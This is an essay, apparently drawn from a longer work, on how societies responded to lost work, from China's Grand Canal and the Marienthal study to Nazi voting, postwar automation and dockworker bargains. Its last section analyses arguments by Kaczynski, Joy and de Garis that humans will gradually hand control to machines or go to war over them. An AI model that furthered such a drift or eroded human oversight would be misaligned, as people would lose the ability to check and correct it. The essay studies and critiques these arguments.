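The canal's grain crews had an officially approved association, the Cao Bang, which by the late eighteenth century had more than 50,000 registered members and controlled tens of thousands of boats. Historians report that as the canal economy declined, associations of sailors and dockworkers turned into gangs and secret societies. Unemployed canal workers contributed to the Nian Rebellion in the mid-nineteenth century and to the Boxers at the end of that century. The Cao Bang was the main forerunner of the Green Gang, one of the most powerful criminal organisations in early twentieth-century China. Cao and Chen found that the gang's senior members were concentrated around the old canal.

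The violence did not save the canal, which the government formally closed in 1901.

### Marienthal after the mill

Around 1930, Austrian socialists were arguing over whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. According to Marcus's *Austria*, the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested settling the question by studying Marienthal, a village of 1,486 people near Vienna. The village had grown up around a textile mill founded in 1830. The mill closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930, and demolition began almost at once. The workers could see the rubble from their windows.

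Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel reported in *Marienthal*, first published in 1933, that 367 of the village's 478 households had nobody in work, and that nearly all of these lived on unemployment relief. Incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages. Relief ran out after a set period, and the authorities could stop it at once if they caught someone earning. One man lost his relief for earning a little money playing the mouth organ. Owners no longer reported missing cats and dogs, because somebody had probably eaten them.

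The researchers spent about 120 working days in Marienthal, mostly in the winter and spring of 1931–32. To avoid being just spectators, they handed out clothes, offered free medical consultations and taught dressmaking and gymnastics, which also got them into people's homes. They opened a file on every household, recorded 62 life histories and asked 80 people to write down how they spent a day. They also collected meal diaries, shop accounts, library records and club membership figures, which gave them an unusually thorough check for the time on what people told them.

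According to a summary by the psychologist Oeser, the researchers classified 23% of families as unbroken, 69% as resigned and 8% as broken. Broken families had stopped looking after their children or keeping up appearances. Resigned families still functioned but had come to expect very little.

### Less interest in politics with more time for it

Marienthal had been a political village. Its workers had struck for higher wages in 1890, until the army stopped them, and joined a national textile strike in 1925. Social Democrats had built a clubhouse in their spare time. After people lost their jobs, they had more time for politics but did less of it. Jahoda and colleagues found that membership of the Social Democratic Party fell by a third between 1927 and 1931, even though unemployed members paid only a token fee. Subscriptions to the party's serious newspaper, the *Arbeiterzeitung*, fell by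 60% between 1927 and 1930. A lighter paper with the same politics lost only 27%, although it cost the unemployed more than twice as much, so saving money cannot be the whole explanation.

Other reading declined too. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had abolished its borrowing charge and bought more books. The villagers also let the park they had once been proud of run wild.

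Many of them also lost their sense of time. Oeser reports that 88 of 100 men carried no watch and that people came late even to meals. A researcher noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often, so the team hid and timed them with a stopwatch. The women had lost their wages but still had households to run, and Jahoda and colleagues concluded that they were unpaid rather than unemployed.

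Despite their resignation, people went on looking after their immediate interests. Of the 478 families, 392 kept an allotment, and many bred rabbits. Some organisations gained members, including the cremation society and the cycling club, which offered direct financial benefits such as insurance. People dropped activities whose rewards were distant or uncertain, as the rewards of politics usually are.

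The membership figures have some weaknesses as evidence of apathy. They start in 1927, two years before the mill began to close. A German nationalist athletic club lost 52% of its members by 1931 and a nationalist singing club lost 62%, but both were gradually merging with a new local branch of the Nazi Party, so some of the missing members may have become more political. The researchers also didn't study a comparable village that still had work, and Lazarsfeld later admitted that their sampling had probably never been very good.

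The effects of idleness are also hard to separate from those of poverty. Lazarsfeld thought idleness was the more important subject of the study, and the contrast between men and women supports his view, but attitudes also varied with income. An adult in an unbroken family typically had about 34 schillings a month, while one in a broken family had between 19 and 25. If such a small difference in income went with such different states of mind, the study cannot show how people would live without work on a comfortable income. Trials of regular cash payments address that question more directly.

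One resigned village also does not show that Austrian workers in general had given up. In 1934 the labour movement rose against the authoritarian government that had taken power, and lost. The government then banned all Social Democratic organisations. The movement had already lost a third of its members in one of its strongholds, which presumably left it weaker in 1934, though nobody can say by how much.

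### Who voted for the Nazis

Lazarsfeld suspected that Hitler's early success came partly from taking unemployed men into barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. That may be true of the men who marched for the Nazi party, but most of its voters were not among them.

German output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1932. The share of eligible voters who voted for the Nazis rose from less than 3% in December 1924 to 15% in 1930, 31% in July 1932 and 39% in March 1933, though historians generally do not regard the March 1933 election as free or fair. In July 1932 the Nazis and the far left together won more than half of the votes cast, so no majority in parliament was possible without one of them.

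*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) tries to identify which occupational groups moved furthest towards the Nazis. This is difficult because Germans voted in secret. Researchers know how many people in each district voted Nazi and how many were unemployed, but not how many were both. If districts with many unemployed people voted heavily for the Nazis, those votes could still have come from their frightened neighbours.

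The study narrows the possibilities in two steps:

1. It uses limits that must be true. If a district had 635 Nazi voters and 247 domestic employees, for example, somewhere between none and 247 of those employees voted Nazi.
2. It uses the pattern across 681 districts to estimate where between those limits the answer probably lies. It does this separately for mainly Protestant and mainly Catholic districts and for three levels of unemployment.

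Most groups moved towards the Nazis by about as much as the country as a whole, much as voters in other democracies swing together against the government when the economy is bad. The unemployed moved less, and disproportionately supported the Communists and, in Protestant areas, the Social Democrats. Shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers and other self-employed people moved most, along with domestic employees and relatives who helped in family businesses. King and colleagues call these groups the working poor, people whose incomes had fallen in the slump but who were in little danger of unemployment.

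By this estimate, about nine in ten self-employed people in Protestant districts with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932. That share is suspiciously high. For each area, the method has to estimate 30 unknown quantities from 11 known ones, and it uses occupational data from 1933 even for the earlier elections. The model also finds that self-employed people in Catholic districts with high unemployment leaned strongly towards the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party. King and colleagues could not explain this result and think it may be an error of the method. The direction of the main result is more believable than its size, particularly because earlier research also found that the unemployed turned mainly to the Communists.

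### Why the working poor and the unemployed parted ways

King and colleagues explain the split by what each party offered. The Communists had policies for people without jobs. The Nazis promised to revive the economy while protecting private property, which meant little to somebody who had neither a job nor a shop. A struggling shopkeeper gained nothing from unemployment benefit and had property to lose. Many self-employed people also felt a kind of displacement, because they feared that falling earnings would force them to give up their independence and work for a large firm.

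The study estimates that 44% of Protestants voted Nazi, compared with 16% of Catholics. The Catholic Church told its members not to vote for the Nazis and supported the Centre Party, which had ties to a network of local associations and welfare programmes. Nazi farm policy, which favoured passing each farm undivided to a single heir, was also unattractive in the Catholic south and west, where families could live on small plots. Domestic employees and farm workers there mostly stayed with the Centre Party. They had reason to stay, but the Church's influence is hard to separate from that of the material help.

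Meanwhile, between March 1930 and July 1932, the government dismantled the unemployment insurance it had introduced in 1927. Naked Capitalism's *Fiscal Austerity and the Rise of the Nazis* (2020), a reposted column in which researchers summarise their own work, concludes that austerity played a critical part in the Nazis' rise, even after allowing for the downturn. But if the unemployed mostly turned to the Communists, the cuts must have won the Nazis votes largely among people who still had work or a business. That is plausible, because austerity also affects people through taxes and public services. If so, protecting only those who lose their jobs could miss many of the voters most likely to turn against democracy.

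Of the three cases, Germany is the clearest example of a public reaction destroying the institutions that gave people a say. Once the Nazis controlled the state, the shopkeepers who had voted for them could not vote them out. King and colleagues find nothing extraordinary in how these voters behaved, which is worrying because other voters might do the same.

### Why the responses differed

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. At the rate Cao and Chen found, a place the size of Marienthal would have had one extra rebellion about every 17,000 years. Most of the people who lost their living on the canal may therefore have been as resigned as the Austrian mill workers. A rebellion needs only a small, determined minority, and the Qing court's chronicle did not record the people who stayed at home.

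The minority on the canal had boatmen's associations, which were still useful after the work had gone because they could turn to crime and violence without needing an employer. Marienthal was also well organised, but its trade union was useless once there was no mill to strike against, and its party worked through elections that one village could do little to influence.

The people of Marienthal had few other jobs to go to. Factories in the neighbouring villages sometimes paid less than relief, although the villagers would still walk for hours to get the work. Relief may have discouraged protest because the authorities could take it away. The leniency of local officials, who mostly ignored the theft of coal and the poaching of fish, may have discouraged it too. But families with no relief at all do not seem to have been more rebellious than the rest, and the researchers describe one such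 household as tidy and in utter despair.

Cao and Chen found no sign that rebellion rose along the canal because the state had less power to suppress it there. Counties with large garrisons in the 1750s did not become especially rebellious, and existing rebel groups attacked canal counties less often than before. A weaker state could still have been a cause, because their method compares counties with one another and cannot detect a weakness that affected all of them. By the 1850s the Qing government was fighting for its survival. Under a stronger government, the same loss of work might have led to fewer rebellions and more of the resignation seen in Marienthal. The German state was strong enough to keep order, but this did not protect it against a party that could win power through elections.

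Who was recruiting also mattered. When the Taiping army reached a region, local rebellions became less common, and Cao and Chen suspect that people who might have started one joined the Taiping instead. In Marienthal the Nazi branch was new, and the party that most villagers knew had little to offer beyond calls for patience. In Germany several mass movements were competing for discontented people, and the Nazis were especially good at reaching those outside politics. King and colleagues estimate that, in Protestant districts, about half of those who had not voted or had backed a minor party in 1930 voted Nazi in July 1932. Nobody knows how many of them had been resigned like the people of Marienthal, but their earlier absence from politics was a poor predictor of what they would do once a movement tried to recruit them.

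## The automation debate after the Second World War, 1948 to 1966

The English machine breakers were defending particular trades. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, raised a broader fear in a letter to a newspaper, suggesting that machines were evolving faster than people and would one day rule them. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" for the unemployment that arises when a society finds ways to save labour faster than it finds new uses for it. He expected this to be a temporary phase on the way to a fifteen-hour working week.

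After the Second World War, engineers began to build machines that could take measurements, calculate and correct their own errors. Some Americans concluded that employers might soon have little use for workers of any kind. They were wrong about the 1960s, but for reasons that may not apply to machines that can do most mental work.

### Machines as slave labour

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In a passage from *Cybernetics* (1948) that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces, he wrote that automatic machines had turned Butler's fear from a metaphor into an immediate problem. He said the machines would give people a new set of mechanical slaves, whose work would have "most of the economic properties of slave labor".

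Wiener (1950) argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that a free worker who competes with slaves has to accept a slave's terms. A slave owner pays for the slave's purchase and upkeep but pays no wage, so the free worker cannot charge more than a slave costs. If a machine takes the slave's place, the most the worker can charge is the cost of buying and running the machine. That could be less than a person needs to live on, even if the machine does the job no better than a person. But the argument covers only the jobs that machines can do, so how worrying it is depends on how many other jobs are left. People who do those jobs may even earn more.

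In August 1949 Wiener tried to warn the unions by writing to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. In the letter (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, 1949), he explained that a leading corporation had asked him whether to invest in control mechanisms. He knew he would tell it to build a small, cheap, fast computer that took readings from instruments such as thermometers and photoelectric cells, moved the machinery, and checked the result. He wrote that manufacturers could mass-produce such a device and program it for many jobs, so it would lead to "the factory without employees". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers away from the factories.

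Wiener had refused to advise the company, but he thought others soon would. He offered Reuther two choices and promised to support either. The union could try to suppress the idea, or it could get into the business first and keep the profits for an organisation that served workers. The second proposal was unusual because it would have given workers ownership of the machines, and so some power even if nobody needed their labour.

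*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* recounts that Wiener's dealings with the unions frustrated him and never led to the joint planning he thought necessary. Most union leaders did not oppose automation. Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* quotes a congressional subcommittee that held hearings on automation and reported that no witness, including the union representatives, had spoken against it. Automation began to cost factory workers their jobs in large numbers in the 1960s. This first wave eliminated the jobs of over a million people, of whom 160,000 belonged to Reuther's union. Wiener had been roughly right about the timing for car workers, but there was no general collapse in employment.

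### What happened to the horses

In December 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief asked readers of The New York Review of Books to think about horses instead of people. American farms, roads and racetracks employed about twenty million horses in 1910. Their food had improved and their working hours had shortened for decades, but then cars, lorries and tractors replaced most of them. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) reports that the combined number of horses and mules peaked at about 26.5 million in 1915 and fell 88% to 3.1 million by 1960.

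Until then, new machines had mostly been good for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay by an economist who writes as tim h, gives the example of the railway between Liverpool and Manchester, which opened in 1830. Within three years, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to one. But railways carried so many more people and goods that more horses were needed to take them to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine eventually replaced horses in nearly all tasks, but it took decades. As late as 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

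Leontief imagined a commission appointed in 1907 to study the future of horse employment. It would have noted steady growth in jobs and oats for horses and recommended more public spending to keep demand high. A decade later, its statistics would have shown output per horse soaring, because farms were producing more with fewer horses. Output per worker can likewise rise because fewer workers are needed, so a rise is not in itself a sign that workers are doing well.

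Economists usually reply that machines make goods cheaper, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things, and producing those things creates new jobs. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that the same argument would have promised new jobs to the horses. Another common reply is comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to give a task to a less productive worker if this frees a more productive one for something else. The horse essay uses an invented example to show where this fails:

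1. A horse can plough one acre a day. A tractor can plough five acres, or haul enough freight to amount to fifty ton-miles (one ton-mile is one ton moved one mile).
2. If the horse ploughs one acre, it saves the tractor a fifth of a day, in which the tractor can haul another ten ton-miles.
3. The farmer gains by keeping the horse only if the profit from those ten ton-miles exceeds the cost of the horse's upkeep.

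A horse can always do something useful, but its work may not be worth the cost of its oats. Feed got cheaper as tractors spread, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as stabling, vets and the farmer's time, did not fall in the same way.

### How people differ from horses

Unlike horses, people can own property. Leontief observed that any horses with shares or valuable land would have prospered long after machines replaced the last draught horse. Ownership would similarly protect people with enough capital to live on. Everyone else would need somebody to give them a share of the machines, or of the income from them, while they still had some bargaining power.

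In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) compared workers to horses but noted that people can also vote. He proposed a shorter working week, with public payments to keep up family incomes. In his fable, horses with votes would have chosen tax cuts and public spending, and would still have lost their jobs. Voters can redistribute the income from machines, but they cannot make their own work necessary again. Leontief was confident that people would never allow themselves to suffer the fate of horses, but he did not ask whether their votes would carry as much weight once nobody needed their labour.

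Finally, people want some things specifically from other people, such as a live concert or a sermon. Racing and riding similarly kept some horses in work. An industry survey that Kilby cites put the number of American horses at 9.2 million in 2003, most of them kept for recreation, but other counts were much lower, and even this one is only about a third of the peak. Human performers have the advantage that their audience is also human, but the audience needs money for tickets. If few people earned wages, this reply would depend on people already having an income secured through ownership or votes. Such work would also give people more employment than power, since a strike by musicians does not cut off anyone's food or electricity.

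### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum arguing that the change had already begun. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, it was the work of W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the socialist writer Michael Harrington, the student activist Tom Hayden, the union leader Ralph Helstein and the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin. Lists of the signers range from 26 to 35 names.

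The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that cybernation could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, but that most people could buy goods only if they had a job, so factories stood idle while people remained poor. It called for the government to guarantee every person and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", whether or not they worked, but did not want to slow cybernation down.

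The committee drew its evidence mainly from the previous few years. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, faster than before. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%, and was about 30% among black teenagers. The committee thought the official count of four million unemployed left out at least four million more people who had given up looking for work or could find only part-time jobs. It also calculated that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts.

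The memorandum also addressed control, warning that Americans might let "an efficient and dehumanized community" emerge by default. It proposed democratic planning agencies at every level of government. It also called for unions to organise the unemployed to give them a voice, and for the government to use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of automation. These proposals reflected an understanding that an income alone would not give people influence.

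Lee White, an assistant special counsel, replied for Johnson's office, according to the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution. On the right, Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* summed up the demand as paying "people who do no work". On the left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) agreed with most of the analysis but said capitalism could not solve the problem.

### Why unemployment fell

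In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and, from 1965, Thomas Watson of IBM. *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission's February 1966 report, rejected the idea that excess productivity would soon make jobs obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown about 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% in the decades before. But part of the acceleration came from farming, and the commission found no break sharp enough to suggest a technological revolution.

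The commission blamed high unemployment on weak demand. It reasoned that if the labour force grows by 1% a year and output per hour of work grows by 2%, total output has to grow by about 3% a year to keep unemployment steady, unless people work shorter hours. Between 1953 and 1960, output grew by only 2.4% a year and unemployment rose. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise. After 1960, output grew by more than 4.5% a year, helped by a large tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

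Unemployment continued to fall, averaging 3.8% in 1966 and 3.5% in 1969. The Vietnam War explains some of the fall, because military spending raised demand and the draft took young men out of the labour market. But most of the fall came before the end of 1965, when the military build-up was still recent. The government had raised demand fast enough within two years of the committee saying that this was proving impossible.

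The commission thought displaced workers would need help. Coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in seven years. New farm machinery had pushed many black workers off the land and into cities just as factories there were cutting the jobs they could have done. The commission recommended 500,000 public service jobs to start with, and asked Congress to study a guaranteed minimum income. It thus accepted a cautious version of the committee's main remedy, though it rejected the committee's diagnosis. Reuther and four other members added that the report lacked urgency and that the remaining obstacles were "essentially political".

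### Would more demand work again?

The commission summarized its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". When Americans spent more in 1965, companies had to hire people to meet the demand, because machines could do only a small part of the extra work. A computer could run a payroll, but it could not teach a class, nurse a patient or write its own programs. If machines could do most of these things more cheaply than people, higher spending would mainly lead companies to buy more machines. Theobald and another signer, James Boggs, made this objection in a footnote to the 1964 memorandum. They expected machines to fill any new jobs of the usual kind, so they had little faith in the public works that the other signers proposed. Their reasoning was sound, but the machines of 1964 could not do most of those jobs.

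The author of the horse essay gives a small model of when wages would hold up. Total output comes from people working with equipment and from machines working alone:

output = A_h × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + A_r × K_r

L is the amount of human labour. Capital is divided into K_h, which people work with, and K_r, which runs without them. A_h and A_r measure how productive each method is, and α is labour's share of the output that people help to produce, traditionally about two-thirds. Owners put their capital wherever it earns most. As A_r rises, they move equipment from people to full automation, which lowers the value of an hour of human work. Wages stay level only if A_h grows at 1−α times the rate of A_r, or about a third as fast. If automated production improves by 10% a year, people working with machines have to become about 3.3% more productive a year, not counting any gain from having more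 equipment. If their productivity grows by only 1% or 2% a year, wages eventually fall below what people need to live on.

The model is very simple. It assumes that machines can make everything people can, and it leaves out land, government and any preference for human service. But it shows that past success depended on which of two rates of progress was faster, and that people could fall behind even while becoming more productive every year.

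Critics of today's forecasts often cite earlier ones that failed. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) lists alarms about automation in 1927, 1964 and 1982. Leontief raised the 1982 alarm in a year when American unemployment passed 10%, and unemployment has mostly stayed far below that level since. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who sees a new era in a few years of high unemployment. It is weaker evidence about machines that could replace people in most tasks, because nobody had such machines in any of those years, and because forecasts of the end of the working horse also had a poor record until about 1915.

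### The dockworkers' bargain

Dockworkers on the US West Coast were already bargaining over machines when the Triple Revolution committee wrote its memorandum. Their union was the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, led by Harry Bridges. Since the 1930s they had limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once and set a minimum number of men to work a ship. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes gangs of eight in which four men worked while four drank coffee and played cards. In the late 1950s Bridges and his colleagues decided that they could not resist new methods forever and should sell their consent while it was still worth something.

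The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out the terms that this association of shipping companies and other port employers signed with the union in October 1960. The employers gained the right to change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need, provided they did not make individuals work dangerously hard. In return, they promised to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund would pay benefits on retirement, death and disability, and guarantee weekly pay if new methods reduced the available work. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, just under one day's share of their annual payment.

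The agreement lasted better than the wage settlements that English employers made after riots, because an employer could not easily gain an advantage by ignoring its terms. Federal officials had recognised a single union for nearly the whole West Coast in 1938, and that union bargained with an association to which all the large firms belonged.

Carlsson estimates that the employers saved about $200 million by 1966 and that the workers received about $29 million. Men close to retirement, who could leave with a bonus of $7,920, gained most. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the fund still had $13 million in 1966 and the union paid $1,200 to each full-time member. More than a third of the members had voted against the original deal. The writer Eric Hoffer, who worked on the docks, said that his generation had no right to "sell for money" the conditions that an earlier generation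 had handed down.

### The men who came later

The fund's guarantees covered only "present fully registered" men, those who already had full status in 1960. Below them was a second class of regular workers, called B men. Weir (1967) reports in *B Men and Automation*, a fierce attack on Bridges, that they paid dues but had no vote, and got the heavy, dirty jobs that the full members, or A men, had passed over. They helped earn the money for the fund but could not draw on it, and neither could men who became full members after 1960. In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 B men, most of them black, from the docks after secret trials.

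For many others, B status was temporary. The Pacific Maritime Association (1998) reported that B men usually became A men within five years. The people who lost most may have been the young men who would once have been hired on the docks but never were, and who had no vote on the 1960 agreement. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), the number of union dockworkers on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, although the agreement banned employers from laying off fully registered men because of higher productivity. Employers and the union cut the workforce by restricting recruitment as older men left.

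The remaining dockworkers kept considerable bargaining power because ships still could not load without them. In 1971 and 1972 about 15,000 of them closed the Pacific ports for 134 days, mainly over who would pack and unpack the new shipping containers. The bureau's *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* reports that the settlement guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men half as much. The employers also agreed to pay a tax on containers that other workers had packed near the ports, but a federal judge soon ruled it illegal. The union protected its members' incomes more successfully than its control of the work.

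Later contracts repeated the exchange. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* describes one that let employers install more labour-saving technology and guaranteed every unionised dockworker a job until retirement. In 2019 the Pacific Maritime Association cited the 1960 agreement to defend the automation of a terminal in Los Angeles.

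## The argument that people will hand over control themselves, 1995 to 2026

The West Coast dockworkers knew in 1960 that they were giving up control over their work, and they were able to demand payment for it. A more pessimistic argument is that people in general will give up control of their future without bargaining, because accepting a machine's decision will usually be sensible. Theodore Kaczynski wrote the best-known version in 1995.

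Between 1978 and 1995, Kaczynski murdered Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray with bombs and injured 23 other people. *The Unabomber's Ethics*, a paper on his views, recounts that he had been an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley before he moved to a cabin in Montana. He threatened to kill more people unless newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), which he signed with the initials FC. The Washington Post published it after the Attorney General and the director of the FBI recommended doing so.

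The argument does not excuse his crimes, but they are not evidence that it is false. Keeping the two separate has become more important since the anti-technology violence of 2026.

### How the drift would happen

Kaczynski asked readers to suppose that machines could do everything better than people. He did not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. His reasoning ran roughly as follows:

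1. As society's problems become more complex, machines make better decisions about them than people do.
2. People accept those decisions because they like the results.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make at all.
4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would "amount to suicide".
5. The machines are therefore in effective control.

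He also considered the possibility that people would keep control. In that case, he expected a tiny elite to hold it. Everyone else would be superfluous, and if the elite was kind, it would look after them like domestic animals.

The passage reached many more readers through Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, described reading it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learning only when he turned the page that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called the attacks murderous but admitted he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

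Joy himself was mainly worried about technologies that could copy themselves and cause destruction, and he wanted researchers to give up some lines of work. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had pounced on the Kaczynski quotation and missed this main concern. Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies Joy feared were inevitable, and he called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. That answer is not much help against the drift argument, which is about whether oversight can last.

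### Where the argument is strong and where it fails

Machines can clearly make better decisions where people agree on what a good result is. According to Mills, people who favour handing decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once there is statistical evidence that the cars are safer. Budgets have no agreed measure of success comparable to a crash rate. A machine might predict the effects of a new tax better than any official, but people would still disagree about who ought to pay it.

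This limits the first step less than it seems, because governments often turn political questions into measurable ones. Suppose a health ministry decides that success means shorter waiting lists. A machine may soon manage the lists better than the officials did, and after a few years hardly anyone may remember that the ministry could have chosen a different goal.

The second step understates the pressure on people to accept machine decisions, which they may do because their competitors do, even if they dislike the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as "roon", who observed that opposing a handover is easy in principle. But roon thought that working with the coming world of machines had been the best predictor of success for decades, and that organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goals. A bank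 that has a person review every loan may lose customers to one that does not. Competition makes the drift more likely, but a rule that applied to every bank would remove the disadvantage of keeping human reviewers, a remedy missing from Kaczynski's version.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI can follow people's intentions faithfully and still reduce their ability to make choices later, partly by influencing what they intend. Their simple simulations show that such a loss is possible, but not how common it would be among real people.

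It is harder to judge whether decisions will become too complex for people. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. No single person understands all of finance now, but different people understand different parts, and together they can usually find out why something went wrong. People can also check many decisions they could not have made themselves, much as a passenger can tell that a timetable works without being able to write one. Kaczynski's third step requires even this checking to fail, which may begin to happen simply because there is too much to check. Anthropic said its AI model, Claude, was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Nobody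 can read all of that code carefully, even though an engineer can read any piece of it.

The last step is the weakest, because people can depend on a system without being controlled by it. A city cannot turn off its electricity without people dying, but residents can still change the company that runs the grid, the prices it charges, or one power station at a time. Kaczynski wrote as if people could only obey the machines or shut them all down, and he left out replacing or redirecting them.

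His manifesto does give a reason to think this option could disappear. FC distinguishes technology that a village craftsman could make from technology, such as the refrigerator, that needs a large organisation, and argues that people would take generations to recover the second kind after a collapse. Human expertise can be lost in a similar way. A country that had stopped training tax inspectors could not easily put people back in charge of its tax office, even if only the software had failed.

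Kaczynski's remedy does not follow from any of this. He wanted to destroy industrial society and accepted that the survivors would live as peasants, herders and hunters. Destroying it would bring about the ruin he warned of in his fourth step, without asking the people who would have to live through it.

### De Garis's forecast of a war

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who had tried to build artificial brains, expected a war rather than a gradual handover of control. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that people would split over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than humans. The "Cosmists" would regard building them as humanity's highest purpose, while the "Terrans" would oppose it because they considered the risk of extinction unacceptable. He thought the Terrans would eventually attack, because they would rather lose billions of people in a war than risk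 losing everyone, and they would have to act before the machines became too powerful to stop.

He estimated the number of deaths by assuming that weapons would keep getting deadlier, as they had in earlier wars. This might show how bad such a war would be, but it is no reason to expect one.

Some people do hold each of these views. Teslo describes people in San Francisco who would accept human extinction if something better replaced humanity, and quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis which says that "man evolved to mine the silicon". She adds that this view does not seem to be common. On the other side, Teslo (2026), a critic of handing control to AI, reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 58% of American adults in a 2026 Blue Rose Research poll said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

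But a war needs two organised and armed sides, and people who say in a survey that they would push a button have not organised or armed themselves. De Garis also gave too little weight to the people in between, who dislike where AI is heading but use it at work every day. Kaczynski's argument is about these people. Both forecasts could come true if an early fight against the machines failed and people then slowly came to depend on them.

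### What people do with less need to work

A handover of control would be easier if people who no longer had to work also lost interest in public life, as many did in Marienthal. Trials of regular cash payments can show whether the same happens without that village's extreme poverty.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest such trials. From late 2020 it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so any later difference between the groups most likely came from the larger payments.

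*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced recipients' labour market participation by 2 percentage points and their working time by 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week, or about nine eight-hour days a year. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes were about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not move into better jobs or significantly increase their education or training overall, although younger recipients may have studied more.

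The money led people to work somewhat less, but very few stopped working. This is not surprising, because $12,000 a year is not enough for most American households to live on, the recipients knew the payments would end, and employers still wanted their work. The trial is therefore good evidence about the effects of a modest income supplement, but poor evidence about how people would respond if employers no longer needed them.

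In a companion study, Broockman and colleagues found that the payments had little effect on political participation. This is modest evidence against both the fear that guaranteed money makes people passive and the hope that people with more money and time will become more active citizens.

*Time Use During the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013) used American time diaries from 2003 to 2010 to measure what replaced paid work when hours fell. Leisure, mostly sleep and television, took up about half of the lost hours. Unpaid work at home, such as cooking and repairs, took up about 30%, and looking for a job took up between 2% and 6%. Nothing in the diaries suggests that people use free time mainly to take part in running their society, which they would need to do if voting and organising had to replace the influence they once had through work. However, most of these people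 presumably expected to work again, and people with no such prospect might spend their time differently.

### Whether people want machines to govern

Survey results vary widely depending on the question. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were against. Because the proposal would have removed some politicians, part of the support may have come from people who disliked politicians more than they trusted AI.

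Blue Rose polled just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Sixty-five percent opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed it, and 15% were unsure.

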